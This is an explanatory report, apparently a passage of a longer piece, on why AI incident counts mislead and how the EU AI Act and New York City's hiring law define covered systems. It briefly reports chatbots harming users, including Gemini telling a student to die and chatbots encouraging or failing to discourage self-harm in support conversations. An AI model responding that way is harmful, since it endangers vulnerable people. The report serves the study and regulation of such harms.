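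Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have checked part of the database against a stricter standard. According to CSET, they classified nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. Two annotators independently answered questions about each incident, including whether it involved an AI system. The instructions, in AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, were to answer "maybe" when it was hard to tell AI from "an automated system or expert rules system", so rule-based programs were neither clearly counted as AI nor clearly excluded.

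The sector totals in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* suggest that annotators judged at most about a third of incidents not to involve AI, and possibly far fewer. CSET recognises an AI harm only if someone or something experienced a harm, or a risk of it, that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The annotated incidents have 268 sector labels between them, and 174 of these, or 65 percent, belong to incidents that met the whole definition. The other 35 percent include any incidents without an AI system, but also those that failed for other reasons, such as an unclear link between the system and the harm. The estimate is rough because one incident can have several sector labels.

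That ceiling does not necessarily apply to the whole database. CSET did not choose the incidents at random, as Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, and the AIID has more than doubled since the annotators finished.

### A refused loan and a rude chatbot

Before a harm can appear in a database, it has to get through what Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel of six filters. One of their examples of a harm that rarely does so is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English isn't the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes. Suppose such a model leads a bank to refuse a woman a loan:

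1. Detection: someone has to be able to notice the harm. She sees one refusal, and the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many applicants.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise an AI failure. The bank's letter mentions her "credit score", so she blames the bank, or herself.
3. Recording: a record has to exist and survive. The bank may replace the model and delete the old scores.
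4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who will report it. The bank has no reason to publish it, and she can't afford a lawyer.
5. Capture: a database has to pick up the report. A local newspaper story about unfair lending may carry no AI tag, and the AIID's contributors may not read the language.
6. Scope: the event has to fit the database's definition. The AIID would probably accept it, because the model makes predictions, but by now the case is very unlikely to have got this far.

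Suppose a chatbot tells a student to die, as Google's Gemini did in November 2024. The student can see the harm at once and knows that the program is AI. The conversation is already in writing, anyone can post it online, and journalists will call the chatbot AI in their headlines.

The label "AI" mainly affects attribution, capture and scope. It also has some effect on disclosure, since an editor may be keener on a story about AI than on one about lending. The shares of cases that pass each filter multiply, so even mild filters together remove most cases. If half of all cases passed each filter, 1 in 64 would reach the database. If new vocabulary raised the share passing the attribution filter from 10 to 30 percent, the count would triple with no increase in harm.

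However, the chatbot's message would probably get more coverage than the loan case even if everyone called both systems "software", because it is shocking and new, and one screenshot is enough to prove it. The AIID does include some incidents involving familiar single-purpose programs. One of Hoffmann's examples is a scheduling algorithm at Starbucks that gave workers unpredictable shifts, often at short notice. She thinks such undramatic cases may be underrepresented because the database reflects what journalists find interesting.

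Nobody seems to have measured how many harms are missing from AI incident databases only because the system involved wasn't called AI. Researchers could start with records that include cases whether or not anyone used the term, such as complaints to a financial ombudsman about automated decisions. They could then check whether, among cases of similar severity, those described as AI were more likely to appear in the databases.

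Some evidence suggests that companies' willingness to attribute harm to AI can change quickly. Allmendinger and colleagues studied the risks that companies involved in AI incidents disclose to US investors. The share disclosing any harm from AI rose from 13 percent at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 46 percent two years later. Only 6 percent of new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Companies were also using more AI by then, so some of the new warnings reflected new risks. But if journalists and victims changed their habits in the same way, a growing share of harms would have been attributed to AI.

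### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses a Dutch scandal to show how badly some harms fit into a list of incidents. The authorities in the Netherlands wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many families fell into severe financial difficulty, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned over the scandal.

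The AIID lists it as Incident 101. The title gives a "Discriminatory Algorithm" as the cause and doesn't mention AI. Under the 2026 guide, a program that picks out likely fraud counts as AI because it makes predictions or classifies people. Someone who counts only programs that learn from data as AI would first have to find out how this one worked. A news search limited to events tagged as AI could miss articles that refer only to an "algorithm".

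It is also unclear how many incidents the scandal was. The AIID lists it as one, but counting each family's harm separately would give thousands. The scandal is also hard to date. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the authorities introduced the faulty algorithm, and that the harm to a child taken from her parents has no obvious end. A chart of incidents per year counts the scandal once, in a single year, and gives it the same weight as a chatbot's insult.

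The but-for test is also hard to apply. The algorithm was only part of the cause, so officials might have accused some of these families without it, and the evidence needed to identify those families may not exist. The AIID requires only a plausible link between the algorithm and the harm in the episode as a whole, which is reasonable for an archive. But someone using the record to estimate how many people AI has harmed would need to know how many families were accused only because of the algorithm.

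### Why a rising count isn't a rising rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that get recorded

Exposure is the amount of use or contact from which harm could arise. If a database has 20 incidents of some type one year and 60 the next, the count alone doesn't show whether exposure tripled, each use became three times as dangerous, or journalists reported three times as large a share of the harm.

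The AIID's founders modelled the database on air safety records. According to the database's site, deaths in commercial aviation per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. That rate can be calculated because airlines know how many miles their passengers fly. A comparable rate is harder to calculate for an AI system such as a bank's loan-scoring model, because hardly anyone outside the bank knows how many applications the model has scored.

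Hoffmann attributes a surge in AI incidents to wider use of AI, and argues that it suggests current efforts to prevent harm may be falling short. That may be true, and more people may be getting hurt, but the surge alone can't show that precautions are getting worse, because wider use could raise the count even while each use became safer.

To separate these possibilities, Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question in a format they call SORT (Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe): "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the bank, the question could be "Among loan applicants whom an automated model scores, how many creditworthy people does the model reject per year?" If researchers could answer this from the bank's records, the answer would stay the same whatever anyone called the model, because the question doesn't contain the word AI.

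Researchers next estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. Where no direct figures exist, they combine partial sources or ask experts for a range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, they give no estimate. They then classify the problem by whether exposure and harm per use rose or fell. The problem is "escalating" if both rose, "mitigating" if exposure rose but harm per use fell, "concentrating" if exposure fell but harm per use rose, and "receding" if both fell.

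Their main example is the chatbot question from earlier, where exposure means conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm means the ones where the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
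| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |

Matching entries rose sixfold in one database and almost tenfold in the other, while the estimated share of harmful responses nearly halved. Mengesha and colleagues classify the problem as mitigating. Their simulation, which allows for errors in the estimates, gives a weight of 58.6 percent to mitigating, 9.8 percent to escalating and 31.6 percent to no clear answer. The total number of harmful responses still rose by about two thirds, so "mitigating" doesn't mean that fewer people were at risk.

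The fall in the rate is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Based on OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60 percent of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20 percent in the next two months and 8 percent after that. They applied these figures to every company's chatbots. The lower rate for 2025 is therefore an assumption, not an independent finding. OpenAI also ran its evaluations on "challenging" conversations, so the estimates may overstate how often chatbots gave harmful responses in ordinary ones. The example shows that incident counts can rise sharply while the rate falls, but establishing that this happened would require data from the other companies too.

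### What mandatory reports would add

Companies rarely choose to report AI incidents publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved in AI incidents reported fewer than 2 percent of them in filings to US investors. New laws require companies to report some incidents, but mostly not to the public.

The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 applies only to a handful of frontier developers and covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

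The EU's reporting duty could help with the cases that news databases miss. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the bank and its supplier might have to report discrimination that no journalist had noticed, if the model meets the Act's definition of an AI system and the harm counts as serious. The woman would not need to know that AI was involved. Companies can also supply technical details that outsiders lack, which is one reason Hoffmann wants reporting to be mandatory. But Paeth and colleagues warn that companies don't always have the facts either, because their logs may be incomplete or destroyed.

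The share of harms that the EU's reporting duty would cover is hard to estimate. MIT's incident tracker, which uses language models to classify reported incidents, puts 26 percent in the Act's high-risk category and another 5 percent among prohibited uses. Many of these incidents happened outside the EU, and not all would count as serious, so the duty on high-risk systems would have produced reports for well under a quarter of known incidents. It could cover a larger share of all harms, because the incidents that reach the news are probably not typical. Unfair decisions about credit or jobs are easy to miss, and many of them fall into the high-risk category.

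SB 53 would add almost nothing to the record of everyday harm, because a refused loan or a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match is outside its scope. It could, however, reveal serious failures inside AI companies that news reports would miss.

Neither law would improve public counts much. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that SB 53 doesn't require public disclosure either. If authorities do keep a count, it will probably rise at first as companies learn what they have to report. That rise would be another effect of reporting and wouldn't show that AI had become more dangerous.

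Reports from the public and data on how much each system is used would fill much of the gap. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes letting members of the public report incidents alongside companies, with an independent agency to investigate the significant ones. If the form asked only what had happened, the woman could describe her refused loan and leave investigators to find out whether AI played a part. If companies also had to state how many decisions each system made in a year, authorities could divide the harms by that number and compare the rate from year to year.

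## Which systems does the EU AI Act treat as AI?

Under the EU's AI Act, the bank that refused a woman a loan would have to report its model's discrimination only if the model counts as an "AI system". Most of the Act's other rules depend on the same term, including its bans on certain practices and its requirements for software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter. The definition of "AI system" is in Article 3(1) and has applied since 2 February 2025.

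The European Commission, the EU's executive, divides it into seven elements:

| Element | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | The system runs on a computer of any kind, including quantum and biological ones | Almost nothing |
| Autonomy | It acts with some independence from people | Tools that people operate by hand at every step |
| Adaptiveness | It "may" go on learning in use | Nothing, because this is optional |
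| Objectives | It has goals, whether stated or implied | Almost nothing |
| Inference | It works out from its input how to produce outputs | Software that only carries out rules people wrote |
| Outputs | It produces things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Almost nothing |
| Influence | Its outputs can affect physical or virtual surroundings | Almost nothing |

Villalobos-Quesada points out in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* that tax software and rule-based spell checkers also run on machines, have objectives, produce outputs and influence their surroundings. The autonomy requirement hardly excludes any software either. The Commission considers a program autonomous enough if it produces an output by itself after someone types in the data, which ordinary software also does.

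Inference is therefore the deciding element. In machine learning, the word usually means running a trained model on new data, but the Act uses it more broadly. Under Recital 12, one of the explanatory statements at the start of the law, inference covers both producing outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The techniques that make inference possible include machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The recital adds that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

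The Commission thinks the inference requirement refers mainly to how a system is built. A model that a computer derived from data can therefore meet the requirement, even if it applies the same formula to everyone and never learns again.

### How the definition narrowed

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) traces how the Act's definition of AI changed. The Commission's 2021 proposal had an annex listing the techniques that counted as AI. Besides machine learning, it included general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. Critics objected that this would cover a great deal of conventional software. Some also doubted that lawmakers could keep the list up to date with new techniques.

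In a compromise draft, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replaced the annex with two recitals, one on machine learning and one on logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The draft named logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, as a machine-learning technique. The final definition names no techniques and closely follows the OECD's.

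The revised definition no longer covered general statistical methods. It was also no longer clear whether logistic regression counted as AI, as it clearly had before, even though the method had not changed. Someone counting Europe's AI systems under each draft would have got different totals for the same software.

### Three exclusions that resemble the AI effect

The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* that the guidelines were late because Commission departments disagreed about logistic regression, which lenders use widely for credit scoring. The law firm Matheson, in its summary *EU Commission publishes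 Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”*, regrets that they don't provide the legal certainty businesses had hoped for.

Three of their exclusions resemble the AI effect, though to different degrees.

**Long use.** Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, the search for the best value of some quantity. One example is a weather model that uses machine learning to approximate how clouds behave, so that forecasts take less computing. The paragraph says that such systems can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that a possible sign of this is that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years".

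Treating long use as a sign that a system isn't AI comes very close to the AI effect, because people mostly keep using techniques that work. It also means the guidelines don't supply a fixed definition, since a system could be AI when a company installs it and stop being AI twenty years later with no change to its code. However, the Commission says only that long use "could be" an indication, and it doesn't apply the idea consistently, because it counts early expert systems as AI even though they date from the 1970s.

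Paragraph 48 of the guidelines excludes classical heuristics, which are programs that use rules of thumb, from the definition of AI. Its example is a minimax chess program of the kind Korf described. The result is the same as in the AI effect, because a technique that AI researchers developed in the 1950s no longer counts as AI. But the stated reason is that the program doesn't need to learn from data, not that it plays well. The AI effect is fainter where the guidelines compare heuristics with newer technology and say they may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn from experience.

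Paragraph 49 excludes simple prediction systems, meaning any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. One example is predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Such a system doesn't count as AI because it does too little, which is almost the reverse of the AI effect. Few people ever described taking an average as AI, so these examples did not lose a label they once had.

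Read literally, however, paragraph 49 could exclude a neural network because it performs poorly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a network flags 50 claims, of which 25 are fraudulent and 25 honest. It has classified 950 claims correctly, but so would a very basic rule that treats every claim as honest. By this measure, the network would be excluded, although it has cast suspicion on 25 honest people. By another measure, such as the number of frauds detected, it outperforms the rule and would not be excluded. The Commission surely didn't intend to exempt bad systems, but as Villalobos-Quesada notes, the guidelines don't define the performance threshold.

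### Four systems under the guidelines

| System | Reason to count it as AI | Reason not to | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Paragraph 33 uses it as an example of machine learning | Long use | AI system |
| Minimax chess program | Paragraph 39 includes search methods | Paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics | Not an AI system under the guidelines, but open under the Act |
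| Early medical expert system | Paragraph 39 gives it as a prominent example | People wrote its rules | AI system |
| Logistic regression that scores benefit claims | A computer derives the model from data | Paragraph 42 mentions logistic regression | Disputed |

The spam filter is the easiest system to classify as AI, because it learns from labelled examples. A filter that only deletes messages containing words from a hand-written list would fall outside the definition, though its users might never notice the difference. The law gives a clearer answer than the public, since only about half the Americans in Pew's 2022 survey identified spam sorting as a use of AI.

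The expert system is harder to classify, because doctors supplied its rules and Recital 12 says that systems based only on human rules should not count. The best way to resolve this is to look at what the program does with the rules. Suppose one rule states that certain symptoms suggest an infection, and another states which drug to avoid if a patient with that infection has kidney disease. The program can combine them into advice for a particular patient that nobody wrote as a single rule. Paragraph 39 describes this kind of step as reasoning.

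But tax software also combines rules, for example by working out whether someone is a resident and then which rate applies. The guidelines don't specify how much combining counts as inference rather than executing rules. Paragraph 55 also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the medical expert systems that paragraph 39 counts as AI.

Excluding the chess program creates a more direct conflict. The program uses the rules of the game and a scoring formula, both written by people, to search for a move that nobody specified in advance. If combining medical rules is inference, it is hard to see why this search isn't. Paragraph 39 even lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count. Paragraph 48 excludes the program because it doesn't need to learn from data, but that reason would exclude the expert system as well.

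Where the paragraphs conflict, paragraph 39 is more convincing because it follows Recital 12, which explicitly includes techniques that don't learn from data. The choice makes no practical difference for chess programs, since almost none of the Act's duties would apply to them anyway. But it could affect workers. For example, an employer might use a program that searches through possible shift patterns and scores each one with a hand-written formula that penalises employees for past lateness. The Act classifies allocating work by individual behaviour as a high-risk use, so the employer's duties could depend on which paragraph a regulator follows.

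### The dispute over logistic regression

Suppose a benefits office uses logistic regression to estimate the chance that a claim is fraudulent:

chance of fraud = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a starting value plus a weight for each relevant fact about the claim. Take an invented starting value of −4, with weights of 1.5 for a missing payslip and 0.8 for a recent change of address. A claim with both has a z of −1.7 and an estimated chance of fraud of 15 percent. A claim with neither gets 2 percent.

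If officials choose the weights from experience, the program only applies a human rule and is not an AI system. If a computer instead calculates the weights from thousands of past claims, it has derived a model from data, as Recital 12 describes. The two programs could contain the same weights, in which case each claimant would get the same score from either one.

Paragraph 42 makes the second program's status uncertain. It excludes systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Some banks and insurers take this to mean that regression itself is excluded. Villalobos-Quesada thinks it more likely that the Commission meant systems that help to compute regressions. The paragraph's heading and examples, all about making calculations more efficient, support her interpretation. But the paragraph's remark about many years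 of use fits regression much better than recent machine-learning shortcuts, so the banks and insurers' reading is also reasonable.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression stays in scope when people use it to make decisions about others. One of its two main arguments relies on paragraph 45 of the guidelines, which contrasts adjustments that make a system run more efficiently with "adjustments of their decision making models". ICCL says a regression used to judge eligibility for benefits involves the second kind, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

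ICCL also argues that paragraph 42 of the guidelines contradicts the Act. Recital 12 says the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL points out that any one of the three is enough. But the guidelines describe systems that can infer without going beyond basic data processing.

The argument from Recital 12 is stronger. Paragraph 45 concerns systems that adjust themselves automatically, but a benefits office may calculate its weights once and never change them. ICCL's reading works only if that first calculation counts as an adjustment. The recital argument doesn't depend on this, and the guidelines can't override the law they interpret because they aren't binding.

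Villalobos-Quesada is less certain. She applied each element of the definition to SPIDeRR, a logistic regression that estimates the chance of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the symptoms to include, and a computer calculated their weights. She found that the system inferred during development but hardly did so in use, when it performs a sum that a person could do by hand. She also found little autonomy in use, because the system produces a result only when a patient or doctor asks for one. She concluded that it isn't clear from the Act or the guidelines whether SPIDeRR counts as AI.

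The guidelines resolve part of her doubt, because they say that an element of the definition need not be present both when developers build a system and when people use it. They also set a low bar for autonomy, which favours counting SPIDeRR as AI. Villalobos-Quesada replies that if such basic processes are enough, the definition may cover many simple statistical programs that Recital 12 was meant to exclude.

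### How much must come from the data?

Poretschkin and Naeven try to make the question more precise by grading systems according to what the data determine:

| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression with variables that people chose | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several predefined options to use | Automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
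| 3 | The structure of the rules | Decision tree, which learns a series of yes-or-no questions | Yes |
| 4 | The features the model works with | Large language model | Yes |

The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so it can't help decide whether the Act treats the expert system or the chess program as AI. It also doesn't show where the legal threshold lies. The threshold would be above level 1 if logistic regression is excluded, but at level 1 if fitting any model to data counts as inference.

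To see what difference this could make, Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same data on 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as income and past late payments. Both scorecards used logistic regression. For one, software chose the variables and a decision tree divided each into bands, such as income ranges. For the other, people did both by hand. The automated version reached level 3 and the manual one only level 1.

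The two scorecards predicted defaults almost equally well, scoring 0.852 and 0.850 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both gave 8 points to applicants with no payments 30 to 59 days late. One such payment scored −13 on the automated card and −14 on the manual card, and two or more scored −28 and −29. The income bands differed more. If the threshold lies above level 1, two banks could treat many applicants almost identically even though only one would count as using an AI system.

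This is a good reason to doubt that a line between levels 1 and 3 would separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. It doesn't show that the legal line must be lower, since lawmakers can choose an imperfect boundary. But under the Act's wording, a regression whose weights are calculated from data probably counts as AI. National authorities could still follow the guidelines and exclude it.

A fraud flag can delay or suspend a claimant's benefit payment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat an AI system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even if an official then investigates each one. But the general part of the same draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), says that a system must first meet Article 3(1), and that not every automated decision-making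 system does. The office's program could therefore be high-risk or outside the Act, depending on how one reads paragraph 42.

### The case for a narrow definition

Lenders have argued that treating logistic regression as AI under the Act would burden a familiar, well-understood method. *Artificial intelligence getting AI Act ready business*, a paper from the European leasing association Leaseurope, describes such models as deterministic, interpretable and unchanging after deployment. Leaseurope says that it and other financial groups helped persuade the Commission to adopt a narrower interpretation.

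Learning after deployment is optional under Article 3(1), so a fixed model can still be an AI system. A neural network with fixed weights can also give the same answer every time. Interpretability is a stronger argument, because an official can see how much a missing payslip added to someone's score and challenge that weight. But the definition doesn't mention interpretability, and being able to read a weight doesn't make it fair. Villalobos-Quesada suggests that future research consider whether transparency and risk should help decide which systems the Act covers.

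Legal certainty is another common argument for a narrow scope, but it is mainly a reason for a clear boundary, which could also be broad. A rule that every model fitted to data is AI would be about as clear as a rule that regression never is. An unclear boundary does cause real problems. Villalobos-Quesada reports that a Dutch organisation has advised others to "err on the side of caution" when deciding whether the Act applies to them. Researchers and companies may then do unnecessary paperwork for simple statistical tools, and a company that works in several countries may get different answers in each.

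The stronger argument for a narrow definition is that regulating too much software is costly. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal blog post, notes that insurers and lenders commonly use regression for underwriting and credit scoring. Excluding regression from the definition could take many systems that would otherwise be high-risk out of the Act. That would save firms money on documentation and checks, but it would also remove protection where lawmakers thought people most needed it.

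The consequences would be much smaller for most other software. The Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act. The main rules cover prohibited practices, high-risk uses and a few cases where people must know they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. A company's spam filter, for example, can be an AI system without needing a risk assessment or registration.

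"No requirements" is a slight exaggeration, because Article 4 applies to all AI systems. It requires companies and public bodies that provide or use AI to support their staff's understanding of it, though since July 2026 the text has specified that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Firms must also spend some time working out whether they are in scope. But a broad definition would not mean regulating every spreadsheet or spam filter as strictly as a medical device. Most of the extra cost would come from simple models in sensitive uses, such as the one that scores benefit claims.

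### What changed in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act but did not change its definition of an AI system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the same wording in Article 3(1) as before. In Article 3, the regulation only revised the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of two sizes of company.

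The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, adds some evidence on the conflict between paragraphs 39 and 48. A new annex sorts AI systems into types so that authorities can state which ones an independent testing body may assess. One type covers expert systems and "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The annex is part of the law, unlike the guidelines, and it shows that lawmakers think some search programs are AI systems, though not necessarily all.

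The amendment also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as benefits, credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or help to keep safe, products needing independent safety checks, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before these dates get different treatment. If a public authority uses a high-risk system, the authority and the system's provider must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system's design doesn't change. But if a private bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk requirements won't apply to it, even if a court later rules that logistic regression is AI.

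## Can safety duties be avoided by not calling a system AI?

A bank that renames its credit model "decision software" still has the same duties. AI laws apply based on how a system works, what people use it for or who built it, and renaming the system changes none of these. Older laws also apply regardless of the label. In the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), federal agencies said that existing law covers automated systems in general, including those marketed as AI.

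However, the company is usually the first to apply the legal test. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in its slides for auditors, *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, tells employers to consult experts on whether its hiring-software rules apply to their tools. The name can matter here because staff who don't think of a tool as AI may never check whether the rules cover it. Government has the same difficulty. Smart Cities Dive reports that a 2026 state audit found New York City's agencies were not clearly reporting their AI tools and still had no agreed definition of AI.

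A company that wants to escape a duty has three ways to go about it. Here is how each might look for an employer whose software ranks job applicants:

| Way out | What the employer says or does | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Say the system isn't AI | "Our recruiters wrote the scoring rules" | The code, and records of how the weights were chosen |
| Say it decides nothing important | "Our recruiters make the decisions" | How often recruiters depart from the ranking |
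| Redesign it to fall outside the rule | Cuts the weight of the software's score | Who gets hired before and after the change |

Any of these can be honest. A redesign may even be what lawmakers hoped for, if it removes the danger. It becomes avoidance when it removes the duty without removing the risk. Such a change might reduce performance only slightly, since Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built credit scorecard worked almost as well as their automated one.

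### New York City's hiring law

Most of the evidence on whether employers avoid such duties comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

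The city's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets two tests that a tool must meet to be covered. Under the technical test, the software must make predictions or put people into groups, and a computer must at least partly choose the inputs and how much each one counts. A points system that recruiters wrote by hand is therefore outside the law, even if it rejects thousands of people.

The other test is whether the tool serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rule limits this phrase to an employer that does one of the following:

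- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

An employer can't avoid the rule just by having a person make the final choice. In one of the rule's examples, an employer that uses software only to screen résumés at an early stage still needs an audit. But the rule's wording about weight leaves a large gap, because a criterion's weight is a poor measure of its influence.

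Suppose an employer bases 40 percent of an applicant's total score on software and 60 percent on an interview. Ana gets 90 out of 100 from the software and 70 from the interviewer, for a total of 78. Ben gets 30 and 80, for a total of 60. The interviewer preferred Ben, but Ana gets the job. It is unclear whether the law would apply. The employer can argue that it doesn't, since the interview had the larger weight. The city could reply that the software's score overruled the interviewer, and the employer could answer that nobody reached a conclusion until the scores were added.

 

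The same software can therefore create duties for one employer and none for another. Wright and colleagues point out that the only difference may be how each company describes its hiring process.

### 373 employers without an audit report

The team trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job-board profiles as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent). Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

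Five percent may be too high an estimate for employers in general. The team drew its sample from a list that included employers already identified by a pilot study, which had looked specifically for published audits. The rest of the list consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it provides little evidence about warehouses and restaurants.

Nor is 5 percent a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers used a tool that the law covers. If only 16 of the 267 with local openings did, then 14 audits would mean that nearly all of them complied. If 160 did, fewer than one in ten complied. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance": an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether an employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations, which have very different legal consequences under the city's rule:

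| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
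| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit summary |
| It has published the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the summary must be easy to find |

An employer has used classification to avoid the law only if it has a hiring tool and decided that the law didn't cover it, and that decision may have been correct. Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer group, emailed the employers on the team's behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. This helps only a little, because the figure doesn't separate employers with no hiring software from those that had software and considered it exempt.

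One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough for an exemption. Another said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That employer avoided the duty by giving up the software there, so applicants for those jobs no longer face whatever bias it had, although the people who replaced it may be no fairer.

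The best evidence of deliberate evasion comes from interviews for a companion study, in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then refused to publish it. This evasion did not depend on what anyone called the software. The clients had a motive to withhold the audits because of the results they contain. An audit reports an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants get through, the ratio for Black applicants is about 0.85. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but US employment lawyers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so publishing a ratio that low could invite a much more expensive discrimination case.

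Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market fall below that level. The difference could arise because employers published selectively or because careful employers are more likely to commission audits. The study therefore gives good reason to think that some employers hid bad results, but it does not show how many avoided the law by denying that it applied.

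### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller later examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city had reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department responsible.

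These findings show weak enforcement, which makes any attempt to avoid the rules less risky, but they don't show that employers were misclassifying their tools. Both reviews, as DLA Piper describes them, started from audits companies had published, so an employer that considered itself exempt and published nothing would not have been among the 32.

Complaints were unlikely to expose such employers either. An applicant would have to know that software had scored her, suspect that the law covered it and then reach the right department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in two years. The low number is weak evidence that employers behaved well, because most test calls were misrouted.

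The department has promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Such evidence could settle whether a score has less influence than an interview. The department also has more capacity to collect it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

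### How the EU lets providers exempt themselves

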